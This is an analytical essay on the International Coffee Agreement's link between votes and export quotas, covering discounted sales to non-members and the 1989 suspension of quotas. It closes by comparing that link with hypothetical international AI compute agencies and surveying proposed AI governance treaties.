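The eight votes that came with a percentage point of quota share had no monetary value in themselves. They would have been worth as much as that point only if they had later won the exporter another one. The other-milds producers had 186 votes around 1982 and still lost a combined 1.5 points of quota share.

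A small change in shares would not have altered who could block decisions either. If exports had matched the 1987 quota shares, Brazil would have had about 250 votes, far short of the 334 needed to block one. Brazil and Colombia together would have had about 380, and could have lost nearly six percentage points of share before falling below 334. The settlement moved a quarter of that among all exporters. Mexico gained the most share, worth about three votes, and would not have received all of it until 1991, two years after the treaty was due to expire.

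### Did anyone mention votes?

The Costa Rican institute's count of 186 votes is the closest thing to evidence that exporters wanted larger quotas to gain votes. But the group wanted those votes to get larger quotas and better prices, and there is no sign that the reverse was true.

The Federación Nacional de Cafeteros de Colombia told its members that the fundamental objective in 1987 was the highest possible income from coffee exports. Colombia's choices were consistent with this. While quotas were suspended, it supplied 17.2 per cent of the coffee that importing members bought from exporting members, compared with about 15 per cent under quotas. It would have gained around four votes after a full calendar year at that level, but it still worked to restore quotas.

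Jamaica and Malawi could not have sought larger quotas to gain votes. Both belonged to a group of small exporters that received only basic votes under the treaty, regardless of how much they exported. Jamaica would have had the same voting power with a quota of 40,000 bags as with one of 17,388.

Brazil's motives are harder to determine because it was willing to give up income for market share, which a country that cared only about that year's earnings would not have done. A large share protected its future sales and strengthened its claim to quota in later talks, and a show of force in the market could make other exporters settle. Dauster spoke of stocks, exports and commercial decisions. Brazil may also have welcomed the votes, but its interest in future sales is enough to explain what it did.

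## How did sales outside the quota market affect shares and votes?

Exporters with small quotas could sell their remaining coffee to countries outside the agreement, usually at a discount, but these sales earned them no votes. If the sales had counted, Indonesia, the largest seller outside the quota market in 1984–85, would have had about 60 votes in June 1986 instead of 45. The sales probably strengthened a country's claim to a larger quota, because they showed that it could find buyers for the extra coffee.

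### Why exporters had coffee left over

Many of the trees that growers had planted after the 1975 frost were bearing fruit by the time quotas returned in 1980. A country that harvested more than its quota could store the rest, sell it at home or sell it to non-members.

The first two choices were poor for many exporters. Producing countries drank only about a fifth of the world's coffee, and storage was inadequate in Costa Rica, Guatemala and parts of Africa (Pieterse and Silvis, *The world coffee market and the international coffee agreement*, 1988). From 1982 many exporting countries also had heavy foreign debts and needed dollars quickly.

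Once an exporter had filled its quota, it could not sell any more coffee to members that year. It therefore gained from selling to non-members at any price that covered shipping and was worth more than keeping the coffee. Many exporters were in this position and undercut one another, and by mid-1984 non-members were paying about half as much as members.

Exports to non-members grew from 4.6 million bags in 1976–77, when there were no quotas and no separate price for non-members, to 11.4 million in 1984–85. Their share of all exports rose from about 9 to 16.5 per cent. Comecon, the Soviet-led trading bloc, bought an estimated 4.3 million bags in 1984–85.

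### A market with two prices

Suppose exporters have 70 million bags to sell. In a free market everyone pays 120 dollars a bag. The exporters then agree to sell members only 58 million bags, 2 million fewer than before. Coffee drinkers cut back only a little when the price rises, so the price for members climbs to 160 dollars. The other 12 million bags go to non-members, who will take the extra coffee only if the price falls to 80 dollars.

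| | Free market | With quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to members | 60 million bags at $120 | 58 million bags at $160 |
| Sales to non-members | 10 million bags at $120 | 12 million bags at $80 |
| Exporters' total income | $8.4 billion | $10.2 billion |

Exporters as a group earn more under quotas, but whether an individual exporter gains depends on the size of its quota. A country with 3 million bags to sell would earn 360 million dollars in the free market. Counting its sales outside the quota market, it would earn 400 million with a quota of 2 million bags and 320 million with a quota of 1 million.

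This country would break even with a quota of 1.5 million bags, half its exports. If it could not sell outside the quota market, it would need a quota of 2.25 million. Low-priced sales outside the quota market therefore made a small quota easier to accept, even though exporters with small quotas complained about having to make them.

### What the right to sell to members was worth

Economists use the term "quota rent" for the extra income from a limited right to sell. Jarvis measures it with a model that he developed with Mary Bohman and later used with her and Richard Barichello. The model treats a country's quota as fixed. The rent is the difference between the price members pay and the price non-members pay, multiplied by the number of bags sold to members.

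For Brazil this gives the average of 635 million dollars a year mentioned earlier. Jarvis had to adjust the members' price first, because Brazil refunded part of its export tax to some importers, who then bid up the quoted price of its coffee. *How Brazil Transferred Billions to Foreign Coffee Importers* puts these refunds at 8 billion dollars between 1965 and 1988. Brazil defended the refunds as a way to expand its exports by charging buyers different prices, but the paper finds this explanation invalid for most of the period.

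The gap was especially wide for Indonesia. Pichop and Kemegue report that in 1981–88 Indonesia received an average of 109 cents a pound from members and 56 cents from non-members. They credit the figures to Bohman, whose work they elsewhere date to 1996, so the original source is probably Bohman, Jarvis and Barichello (1996), *Rent Seeking and International Commodity Agreements*. The figures are second-hand, but they fit Pieterse and Silvis's finding that non-members paid about half price in 1984.

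The difference of 53 cents a pound is about 70 dollars a bag. Indonesia sold members roughly 2.5 million bags a year in the early 1980s, so its quota rent would have been about 175 million dollars a year. Herrmann's estimate of Indonesia's gain from the agreement was much smaller, at 71 million dollars, because he compared its income with what it would have earned in a free market. Without quotas, Indonesia would have received less for the coffee it sold to members but more for the rest.

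By 1984–85 Indonesia was selling about as much coffee outside the quota market as inside it. At Bohman's average prices, it would have received about 82 cents a pound overall. It would have done better in a free market if its coffee had sold there for more than that. Herrmann's figures cover 1982 and 1983, when Indonesia sold less outside the quota market, so they probably overstate its gain in 1984–85.

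According to Jarvis's summary, Bohman and colleagues found that the quota rent moved income from Indonesian farmers and the treasury to exporters, officials and politicians. Exporters lobbied for larger allocations and tried to hide their value. Officials sought payments from exporters, so exporters sold quickly once they had an allocation, which lowered the price Indonesia received. The estimate mentioned earlier, that such waste outweighed Indonesia's possible gain from the agreement, also comes from their study.

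In *The International Coffee Agreement: Economics of the Nonmember Market*, Bohman and Jarvis (1990) used a model of the world market to study proposals to end the discounts. They calculated that many exporters should oppose quotas on sales to non-members unless given a large share of those quotas.

In the example above, suppose new quotas cut sales to non-members from 12 to 8 million bags and raise the price there from 80 to 160 dollars a bag. Exporters' combined income from these sales rises from 960 million to 1.28 billion dollars. But a country that had been selling 2 million bags to non-members, for 160 million dollars, needs a quota of 1 million bags to earn as much as before. If its quota is only 500,000 bags, it loses half of this income.

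### How cheap coffee returned to member countries

The price gap also made smuggling profitable. A dealer could buy coffee meant for a non-member at about half price, ship it to a member country with false papers and sell it there slightly below the usual price. Traders called it "tourist coffee".

Quota evasion began under the 1962 treaty. Pieterse and Silvis, citing earlier work by Fisher, name Liberia, Morocco and Aruba as apparently large exporters, although Morocco and Aruba grew no coffee. Forgery was common enough that in 1965–66 the Organization introduced official stamps and sent each exporter a supply in proportion to its quota.

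In the 1980s some estimates put tourist coffee at 3 million bags. That would have been more than a quarter of all sales to non-members in 1984–85 and about 5 per cent of the global quota. At Indonesia's average price gap, dealers would have made about $210 million before costs.

Smuggled coffee pushed down the price in member countries, which hurt all exporters, including those that sold nothing outside the quota market. The lower price could also lead to a cut in every exporter's quota. Such a cut did not change quota shares, and the smuggled coffee earned no votes for the country that grew it, as long as its original papers recorded a sale to a non-member.

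### Why the rules were hard to enforce

The 1962 exemption for countries where people drank little coffee was meant to raise consumption. The United Nations text lists 31 countries and territories, including China, Poland and South Africa. The list also included Japan and the Soviet Union, even though both belonged to the agreement and had votes as importers. Quotas began to apply to all members' markets, and only to those, in 1976.

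The Council could limit the total that exporters sold to the listed countries. Exporters had to report these sales every month and try to include a ban on re-exports in their trade agreements. The Council could also require special marks on the bags, or bank guarantees from the buyers.

If coffee sold to a listed country turned up in an unlisted one, the Council deducted that amount from the original exporter's quota. If this happened a second time with the same listed country, the Council could remove it from the list. These penalties fell on the exporter or the buying country, while much of the profit could go to a dealer who was not a party to the treaty. The Council could deduct only the coffee it could trace.

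The 1962 treaty set no minimum price for the exempt sales. The 1976 treaty added a promise by exporting governments not to adopt or keep measures that would let coffee be sold to non-members on "terms commercially more favourable" than those offered to members at the same time. The Council was to review compliance periodically, but the article set no penalty for breaking the promise.

The promise covered government measures, so a government could say that private firms had chosen to give the discount. The article also allowed for "normal trade practices" without defining them. Coffee varies in quality, which made it easy to describe a discount as the price of a lower grade. The certificate of origin was little help in detecting discounts, since the 1962 form had spaces for the ship, ports, quantity and weight but none for the price.

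A more basic obstacle was that, as Pichop and Kemegue point out, neither the exporting countries nor the non-members had any reason to restrict these sales. An exporter that kept the promise would have lost customers to one that did not, and been left with coffee it could not sell to members.

In April 1985 the Executive Board adopted a stricter rule requiring non-members to pay at least as much as members for coffee of similar quality. The price gap narrowed at first, then disappeared when members suspended quotas in February 1986. Whenever quotas applied, following the rule would have been costly for exporters. In the example above, non-members might buy only 8 million bags at the members' price of 160 dollars, leaving exporters with 4 million bags to store or sell secretly.

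### Did outside sales help a country win more quota?

The 1976 formula for basic quotas, like the one for votes, left out sales to non-members. The stock rule could even penalise these sales, since a bag sold to a non-member no longer counted as stock.

Sales outside the quota market still supported the argument the dissidents made in 1986 and 1987 that the old shares were out of date. The table compares Pieterse and Silvis's export figures with the changes in quota shares that members agreed to in October 1987.

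| Exporter | Sales to non-members, 1981–82 (thousand bags) | Sales to non-members, 1984–85 (thousand bags) | Change in quota share, 1987 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1,450 | 2,571 | +0.24 |
| Brazil | 1,572 | 1,818 | −0.07 |
| Guatemala | 651 | 1,258 | −0.09 |
| Mexico | 38 | 1,026 | +0.42 |
| Colombia | 943 | 919 | +0.04 |
| Costa Rica | 336 | 887 | +0.32 |
| India | 602 | 593 | +0.18 |
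| OAMCAF members | 1,186 | 101 | −0.51 |
| Uganda | 73 | 0 | −0.01 |

Mexico, Costa Rica, Indonesia and India all sold a lot outside the quota market relative to their quotas, and they gained share. The OAMCAF countries had almost stopped selling outside it and lost the most share. Guatemala is the clearest exception, since it nearly doubled its outside sales but lost a little share.

This is weak evidence that the sales themselves led to larger quotas, because countries with growing harvests had more coffee to sell outside the quota market and also a stronger claim to a larger quota on other grounds. The gains were also small. Indonesia's quota increase was only about 5 per cent of what it had sold to non-members in 1984–85.

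### How many votes did Indonesia miss?

Votes depended on basic quotas at first and, from 1976, on exports to importing members, so exporters never gained votes by selling more outside the quota market. Indonesia is a good test of how much this exclusion mattered, because it sold so much coffee there.

In June 1986 Indonesia had 45 votes. Four were basic votes, and the other 41 were based on its exports to members. The voting exporters with basic quotas shared 828 of these export-based votes, so Indonesia had accounted for about 5 per cent of the group's exports to members.

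Those votes reflected average exports in 1981–84. The group shipped roughly 50 million bags a year to members in that period, which puts Indonesia's shipments at about 2.5 million. Converting Pieterse and Silvis's figures from coffee years to calendar years adds about 1.5 million bags a year of outside sales for Indonesia and 9.1 million for the group. If all exports had counted, Indonesia's votes would have been:

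4 + 828 × (2.5 + 1.5) ÷ (50 + 9.1) = 60

The 50 million figure is the least certain, but using 48 or 52 million instead changes the result by at most about one vote. The same method gives estimates for other exporters.

| Exporter | Votes, June 1986 | Estimated votes if all exports had counted |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 252 | 243 |
| Colombia | 142 | 132 |
| OAMCAF (group) | 104 | 99 |
| Indonesia | 45 | 60 |
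| Uganda | 42 | 37 |
| El Salvador | 40 | 37 |
| Mexico | 35 | 39 |
| Costa Rica | 23 | 27 |
| India | 16 | 22 |

Indonesia would have had a third more votes. Colombia would have lost about ten votes and Brazil about nine, although Brazil would have lost a smaller part of its total.

The difference would have grown if quotas had stayed in force. With four years of exports like those of 1984–85, Indonesia would have had about 70 votes under a rule that counted all exports, compared with about 44 under the actual rule.

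These estimates assume that exporters would have sold the same amounts under either rule. But counting outside sales would have given them another reason to offer discounts, since about 71,000 extra bags a year would have earned one vote, whatever their price. Members that objected to cheap sales would have seen exporters gain votes from them.

Even with the extra votes, the exporters that wanted larger quotas could not have blocked a decision by themselves. Indonesia and the nine other-milds producers with votes had 260 between them in June 1986. Counting all exports would have raised their total to about 290, still 44 short of a blocking minority.

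## Why were export quotas suspended in 1989?

Members suspended quotas because neither of two plans for keeping them won the required 70 per cent of both the exporters' votes and the importers' votes. The more popular plan fell 24 votes short among exporters and 224 short among importers. The main disputes were over quota shares, the supply of mild coffee and discounts for non-members. The link between votes and quotas had little to do with the failure.

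### From new quotas to deadlock

At the start of October 1988, members agreed on quotas for the last year of the 1983 treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *New coffee production quotas aimed at stabilizing* (1988) reported a global annual quota of 56 million bags and a plan to keep the average price, then $1.14 a pound, between $1.15 and $1.45.

Talks on a successor to the treaty had started in mid-1988. In November the American representative, Allen Wallis, said that U.S. participation in the next agreement was "in jeopardy". The Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Plummets on News of Discord at Price Pact Meeting* reports his two reasons. Exporters were selling to non-members at a discount, and the mild arabicas that Americans preferred were scarce. By February 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won’t Join Coffee Pact Without Key Modifications*, the United States was refusing to join unless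 producers ended the discounted sales to non-members. Brazil offered tighter export controls.

Some importers preferred a universal quota, a West German idea that would have capped each country's total coffee exports. Exporters could then no longer have sold coffee to non-members on top of their quotas. According to the Federación Nacional de Cafeteros' *Informe al XLVI Congreso Nacional de Cafeteros*, the Colombian growers' report for 1989, producers refused because they expected more coffee to reach member countries and lower the price there, and because they doubted that anyone could enforce the limits. Neagle (1989), in *International Coffee Organization Talks In London*, reported the disagreement in February, and on 20 April Neagle reported that members had again failed to agree.

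Talks broke down in June after ten more days. Montenegro, Aparicio and Langebaek recount in *Análisis de la votación que suspendió el régimen de cuotas* that on 13 June members decided to vote on 3 July. The treaty was due to expire on 30 September, so a deadlock would end quotas.

### What selective quotas changed for each type of coffee

The October 1988 deal included selective quotas, which Brazil and Colombia had proposed. Until then, quotas had followed an average of other-milds and robusta prices. Foli points out that if robusta stayed cheap, demand for better coffee could rise without the quotas releasing more of it. The new system also used the gap between the two prices, allowing more arabica onto the market when it was wide.

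According to the Colombian federation's figures, when members restored 2 million bags of quota in 1988–89, robusta exporters received about 43,000 of them, compared with the 468,000 they would have received from a uniform increase. Cuts that year also fell only on robustas, which lost about 1.17 million bags, while arabica exporters avoided cuts of about 3.8 million.

In 1989 the other-milds producers asked for the two kinds of milds together to get 48 per cent of the basic quotas, as the last column of the table shows. The column's figures for the other two types assume that both would have given up quota in proportion to their size.

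| Type of coffee | Share at start of 1988–89 | Share after selective changes | Share under the 48 per cent demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian milds | 19.8% | 20.6% | Not specified |
| Other milds | 23.6% | 24.3% | Not specified |
| Both milds together | 43.4% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| Brazilian arabicas | 33.2% | 34.2% | 30.5% |
| Robustas | 23.4% | 20.9% | 21.5% |

The selective system raised the share of Brazilian arabicas more than that of other milds, which helps to explain why it failed to satisfy the producers of other milds. The federation credits the system with nearly 2.5 million more bags of mild coffee, but most of that figure is cuts that were avoided. Quotas for milds rose by only about 1.1 million bags from their level at the start of the year.

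The demand for 48 per cent went further and would have given producers of milds about 2.4 million bags more than their starting quotas, out of the roughly 52 million that exporters with basic quotas had to divide. On the same assumption, exporters of Brazilian arabicas would have lost about 1.4 million bags and robusta exporters about 1 million.

### The two drafts

By July most members supported one of two drafts. The table combines the account by Montenegro and colleagues with the West German government's report to parliament, *Internationales Kaffee-Übereinkommen von 1983* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1990).

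| | Brazil–Colombia draft | Other-milds draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Brazil, Colombia, the European Community, African producers, the Philippines | Costa Rica, Guatemala, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Peru, with American support |
| Quotas | Extended to 30 September 1990 | Extended to the same date, but only if members accepted all the conditions at once |
| Quota shares | Left for later talks | 48 per cent for milds, and a new selective system |
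| Sales to non-members | Separate quotas during a transition of at least two years | An immediate end to the two-price market |
| If the plan failed | Free market | A year without quotas while members negotiated a new treaty, then a free market if they had no basis for one by 30 April 1990 |

The European Community negotiated under a common mandate and shared both American complaints. It wanted to end the discounts gradually by bringing non-members into the agreement until members accounted for at least 95 per cent of world consumption. The British government told Parliament that it supported an extension as part of a transition to a new agreement (Hansard, 1989). Germany's coffee trade was less committed, and the German government thought the trade would probably prefer a permanent free market.

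Brazil wanted members to save the agreement first and argue about shares afterwards. The head of its delegation compared the other-milds producers to people who insist on dividing up the rooms of a house before it is built. Delaying the argument suited Brazil, which had the largest share to lose. Colombia took the same side, although its coffee was among the milds that would have gained from the 48 per cent rule. It had large stocks and a well-financed growers' federation, and it feared a collapse in prices more than it wanted extra quota.

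The producers of other milds had heard promises of later talks before, and refused to extend quotas without a larger share. Indonesia supported them, although it grew mostly robusta and would have gained nothing directly from a share reserved for milds. It had far more coffee than its quota let it export, so it may have backed the draft because any reopening of the shares gave it a chance of a larger one.

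### The vote of 3 July

Extending the treaty required the support of 58 per cent of the members, who together had to hold at least 70 per cent of the total votes on each side. An abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against. The table gives the results from Montenegro and colleagues.

| | Exporters' votes | Importers' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil–Colombia draft: for | 676 | 476 |
| Brazil–Colombia draft: against | 221 | 341 |
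| Brazil–Colombia draft: abstaining | 103 | 183 |
| Other-milds draft: for | 251 | 372 |
| Other-milds draft: against | 595 | 0 |
| Other-milds draft: abstaining | 154 | 628 |

Ecuador and El Salvador, both producers of other milds, abstained on the Brazil–Colombia draft, which fell 24 votes short among exporters. Ecuador held 24 votes and El Salvador held 37, so either could have made up the shortfall, but the importers would still have defeated the draft.

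The United States had 279 votes, 22 fewer than it needed to block a 70 per cent majority by itself. Singapore's 18 votes against the draft still left the opposition four short, so the outcome also depended on other importers that abstained or voted no.

The number of votes against the draft is uncertain. Montenegro and colleagues name only the United States and Singapore as voting no, which had 297 votes between them, but their table shows 341 votes against. If every importer that abstained had supported the draft, it would have passed by three votes with 297 against, but failed with 341 against. The Netherlands may have broken with the rest of the Community and voted no. It held exactly the missing 44 votes, and Colombia had counted it among the unsympathetic importers in 1987. However, other combinations of members also add up to 44.

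### What ended and what survived

Later on 3 July the Council adopted Resolution 347 under Article 68(2), the same provision under which both drafts had failed. Members could reach 70 per cent of the votes on each side for a treaty without quotas. They extended the agreement by two years, to 30 September 1991, and suspended from 1 October 1989 nearly all of Chapter VII, which regulated exports and imports.

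The full text is in Tractatenblad's *Internationale Koffieovereenkomst, 1983, met bijlagen* (1989). The only parts of the chapter that stayed in force were Article 38(1), on indicator prices, and Article 43(1), on certificates of origin. Exporters went on issuing certificates, but importers no longer had to collect them. The resolution also suspended Articles 50 and 51, stopped the yearly checks on stocks and ended contributions to a special fund.

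Resolution 347 alone would have left quotas in place until the end of September, but Hansard records that the Council separately decided to suspend them from 4 July. According to the German government, the producers proposed this. Neither source cites the article used, but it was probably Article 33, which covered suspending and reintroducing quotas. With quotas due to end in three months anyway, few exporters would have wanted to keep holding coffee back while others sold.

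The Organization survived the suspension of quotas, along with its Council, budget and statistical work. Members adopted a new agreement without export quotas in 1994, according to Harris (2011) in *Information Central*, but they kept the two sets of 1,000 votes. The International Coffee Organization's *Decisions and Resolutions of the Council* (2005) still based those votes on four years of past trade.

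### What happened to prices

Prices fell at once and stayed low. The New York spot price of Brazilian arabica went from $1.15 a pound in June 1989 to 78 cents in July, and averaged around 70 cents over the next four years. The German government reported in January 1990 that coffee prices had fallen by about half since the suspension.

The Colombian federation compared average export prices for all coffee, loaded on the ship, in the twelve months before and the twelve months after the suspension. The later figures are partly forecasts because the report dates from late 1989.

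| Exporting countries' sales | July 1988 to June 1989 | July 1989 to June 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Price to members, per pound | $1.14 | $0.61 |
| Price to non-members, per pound | $0.86 | $0.56 |
| Total exports | 64.8 million bags | 71.0 million bags |
| Total income | $9.3 billion | $5.6 billion |

Exporters shipped about 10 per cent more coffee and earned 40 per cent less. Consumers received only part of the difference. The federation assumed that retail prices in member countries would fall by about a sixth, which would save consumers $1.4 billion and leave traders, roasters and shops with $1.9 billion more.

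### Which explanations fit the record?

Fixed quota shares explain the split among exporters well. Montenegro and colleagues found that exportable production was about 1.70 times quota for the other-milds producers, but less than 1.15 times quota for Brazil, Colombia and the African producers. Countries with more coffee than quota tended to vote against the Brazil–Colombia draft. El Salvador also fits the pattern, since it had been exporting less than its quota share in the 1980s and did not vote no with its neighbours.

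Their regressions support the same conclusion, but deserve less weight than the simple comparison. They used a linear model because they thought their data unsuitable for logit or probit, two methods designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Their estimates for votes in favour and votes against are exactly equal in size but opposite in sign. That should happen only if no country in the sample abstained, so the sample seems to exclude the countries that did.

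The other-milds producers lost a lot of money by holding out. At the federation's average prices, a country with 1.7 million bags to sell and a quota of 1 million would have earned about 230 million dollars under quotas, including its discounted sales to non-members, and about 137 million in the free market. Even a country with no quota would have earned less in the free market, because non-members had been paying 86 cents a pound under quotas and everyone paid about 60 cents afterwards. Milds sold for more than the average, but their producers would still have earned less without quotas.

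These governments may have misjudged how far prices would fall. The federation, which had opposed these governments, blamed inexperienced negotiators. The governments may also have been thinking more than a year ahead. *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's export quota system*, a World Bank study (Akiyama and Varangis 1989), found that quotas had reduced real export revenue for all but large producers such as Brazil and Colombia. The study also forecast that if quotas ended, prices would be very low in the early 1990s and then recover. A small exporter that shared this view had less reason to accept an unfavourable quota.

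Discounted sales mattered most to the importers, especially the United States. Just before the vote, the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact* described them as central to the dispute between Washington and Brazil. Yet both drafts proposed to end these sales and disagreed about how quickly to do it, so members could have compromised by shortening the transition. A compromise on quota shares was harder because each extra bag allotted to one exporter had to be taken from another.

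The two problems were also connected, because the other-milds producers made many of the discounted sales. Had the United States stopped those sales without winning those producers larger quotas, it would have hurt the exporters whose coffee it wanted. This is probably why their draft combined an immediate end to the discounts with a bigger share for milds.

Changing tastes made that alliance possible. According to Foli, American shoppers spent about $675 million on gourmet coffee in 1989, more than three times the $210 million of six years earlier, while the rest of the market shrank. In a July 1989 bulletin quoted by Harris, the German trader Bernhard Rothfos complained that members had to watch the quality they needed go to non-members at a heavy discount. Montenegro and colleagues also found some evidence that importers short of milds were less likely to support the Brazil–Colombia draft.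 Changing tastes alone would not have ended the agreement, because a more flexible division of quotas could have met the new demand.

There is less evidence that Brazil's domestic politics caused the suspension. The German government reported that Brazil was resisting new talks because of its presidential election, but that was after the suspension. In July, Brazil had sponsored a plan to keep quotas. Brazil and Colombia both voted to extend quotas, and both accepted the extended treaty on 15 September 1989, Brazil provisionally. This contradicts a later news report, IPS's *Britain Expects Progress at ICO Meeting* (1992), which stated that the agreement collapsed when the two countries pulled out. Brazil is partly to blame because it refused to settle quota shares before the extension.

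A weaker Cold War motive in Washington is a plausible background cause. Fear of communism had helped bring the United States into the 1962 agreement, and the Colombian federation thought that importing governments had since become less willing to support producers' development. However, the Berlin Wall fell four months after the vote, and the United States still had strategic reasons to support an agreement. By January 1990 it was taking a very active part in consultations on a new one, partly because it hoped that stable coffee prices would support its anti-drug policy in Latin America. Even then it insisted on quotas that followed the market more closely, which suggests that strategic motives no longer outweighed the complaints of American coffee buyers.

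### Did the link between votes and quotas contribute?

By 1989 exporters' votes had diverged from their quota shares. Brazil had 212 votes in July, 40 fewer than in June 1986, although its quota share had barely changed. Its votes were now based on its exports from 1984 to 1987, and the drought had left it with little coffee to sell for part of that period. Between June 1986 and July 1989, Mexico gained six votes and the French-speaking African group gained 19.

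Meeting the 48 per cent demand would eventually have shifted votes as well. The gain of 4.6 percentage points would have brought nearly 40 votes after four years, divided between Colombia's group and the producers of other milds. The other-milds producers, including those that did not support the draft, had 243 votes in total. Even if they had received all the extra votes, they could not have blocked a 70 per cent majority by themselves.

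The suspension itself is stronger evidence that the dispute was not a contest for votes. Without quotas, the Council decided little that affected an exporter's income, so votes mattered much less. A country that wanted more quota in order to gain votes should have preferred even a poor compromise to a free market.

In any case, the decisive lack of support was among importers. Their votes were based on their own past purchases, so they would not gain or lose votes however exporters divided the quotas.

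### Could different voting weights have saved quotas?

The table shows how the Brazil–Colombia draft would have fared under other voting rules, assuming each country voted the same way. In the second row, exporters have votes in proportion to their quota shares of October 1987, as under the 1962 rule. Brazil would then have had about 260 votes, and the draft would have received perhaps 20 more votes in total than it did.

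| Rule | Exporters in favour | Importers in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rule: 70% of all votes on each side | 67.6% | 47.6% | Fails |
| Exporters' votes follow quota shares | About 70% | 47.6% | Fails |
| The United States has no votes | 67.6% | 66.0% | Fails |
| Two thirds of votes cast on each side | 75.4% | 58.3% | Fails |
| One pool of 2,000 votes, 70% needed | 57.6% combined | 57.6% combined | Fails |
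| More than half of votes cast on each side | 75.4% | 58.3% | Passes |

The draft would have passed only with a lower threshold. Changing exporters' weights alone could not have changed the result. Removing the United States from the count would not have been enough either, because so many other importers abstained.

One weakness of these calculations is that members knew before the vote that neither side had a majority. Some may have abstained because their votes would not change the result. Under a rule that let one side win, they might have bargained harder or given the United States more reason to compromise.

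Even if supporters of quotas had won the vote, they would still have needed American cooperation. Under Article 68, a government that did not accept an extended treaty ceased to be a member. The United States accounted for more than a quarter of the importers' votes and a similar share of their trade. If it had left, exporters could have sold to it outside their quotas, and the market in which quotas held up the price would have shrunk by about the same share. Arthur Stevenson, an analyst at Prudential-Bache, told the Los Angeles Times in November 1988 that traders would probably see an American absence as a "death blow" to the agreement's effectiveness.

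## Would an AI agency with compute limits and votes on one base face the same contest?

Countries in such an agency would probably fight over compute shares mainly because compute is valuable in itself, just as coffee exporters fought over quota shares mainly for the income. Votes could matter more than they did in coffee, since the agency would also decide safety rules. No published proposal appears to combine national compute limits with votes based on compute, so the comparison must use a hypothetical agency.

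### What has been proposed

Most draft treaties would limit the size of each training run, the process that produces an AI model, rather than a country's total compute. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the usual proposal is to set a training compute threshold and regulate AI that exceeds it. Miotti and Wasil's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, took this approach.

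A much more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The same thresholds would apply to every country. Governments would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so neither could outvote the other.

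The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A, the course of action it recommends, would have countries "cap their total robot and compute production" and sell tradable permits to companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes this passage from Larsen and colleagues, who wrote the plan. One critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A would leave bans on unsafe training methods to a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout", which is not a voting rule.

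*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a system closer to coffee quotas. An international organisation would control most advanced compute and later return some of it to countries through quotas based on population and need. Roughly 30 per cent of the members could order a shutdown, but their votes would not depend on compute.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build advanced AI in which votes would be weighted by investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founding members would hold 15 per cent between them. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 operations. This threshold would be the same for everyone, so a larger investment would bring more votes but not a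 higher limit. Changes to the threshold are not among the decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could apparently make them alone.

The US government already limits some countries' access to compute, without a vote. Under rules issued in January 2026, Chinese customers may buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that, under proposed rules, the US government would decide how many AI chips each country gets.

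The International Monetary Fund bases both votes and limits on a member's quota. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) explains that the quota determines a member's votes, its contribution and how much it can normally borrow. Each member gets the same number of basic votes plus one vote for every 100,000 units of quota, a formula that resembles the 1962 coffee rule. However, the Fund limits only its own lending, and a member can still borrow elsewhere, whereas a compute agency would limit what countries do with their own machines.

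### Three versions of the link

An AI agency could copy the coffee agreement's link between votes and limits in three ways.

| Version | Where compute limits come from | Where votes come from | Closest coffee rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted compute | Members vote on each country's limit | The limits themselves | 1962 and 1968 |
| Past date | Each country's share of compute on a fixed date | The same shares | The first years of the 1976 treaty, had quotas applied |
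| Declared use | Members vote on each country's limit | Average declared use over the last four years | 1983 |

The following example uses 1,000 votes and a two-thirds rule, so 334 votes can block a decision. It leaves out basic votes, repeat ballots and the separate votes of importers. Country A starts with 40 per cent of the compute, B with 35 per cent and C with 25 per cent. Each country uses all the compute it is allowed, and the total stays the same. If a vote fails, the existing limits remain in force.

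In round 1, A agrees to give C seven percentage points in return for inspections that A wants. In round 2, two years later, B and C propose taking another six points from A and splitting them equally.

| Version | Limits after round 1 (A, B, C) | Votes in round 2 (A, B, C) | B and C together | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted compute | 33%, 35%, 32% | 330, 350, 320 | 670 | Passes |
| Past date | 40%, 35%, 25% | 400, 350, 250 | 600 | Fails |
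| Declared use | 33%, 35%, 32% | 365, 350, 285 | 635 | Fails |

If votes are based on permitted compute, A's seven-point concession in round 1 leaves it four votes short of a blocking minority, so B and C pass round 2 without it. A ends with 270 votes, B with 380 and C with 350. If A had given up 6.6 points instead, it could have blocked round 2.

The past-date version protects A because members can change the total but not the shares. This also rules out the round 1 deal unless members choose a new date, and C stays at 250 votes no matter how much more compute it could build.

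When votes follow declared use, the two years before round 1, when A used more, still count for half of A's average. This protects A until two more years at 33 per cent bring it down to 330 votes. B and C can then pass the same proposal.

The delay would be less useful if the permitted total were growing. If it doubled every year, the latest year would make up more than half of the four-year average, and A would enter round 2 with 344 votes instead of 365. Coffee quotas grew so slowly that each year counted about equally.

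A government that expected round 2 would refuse the first deal or stop at 33.4 per cent. The link between votes and limits would therefore cause the most trouble for countries near a voting threshold. A country with 60 per cent of the compute could give up seven percentage points and lose 70 votes without losing its power to block. B and C would also have to consider whether A would leave the agency if outvoted, as coffee exporters did with Brazil.

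Cuts in the total raise none of these problems. If the agency halved every country's limit, the votes would stay the same in all three versions.

### Who would hold the votes today

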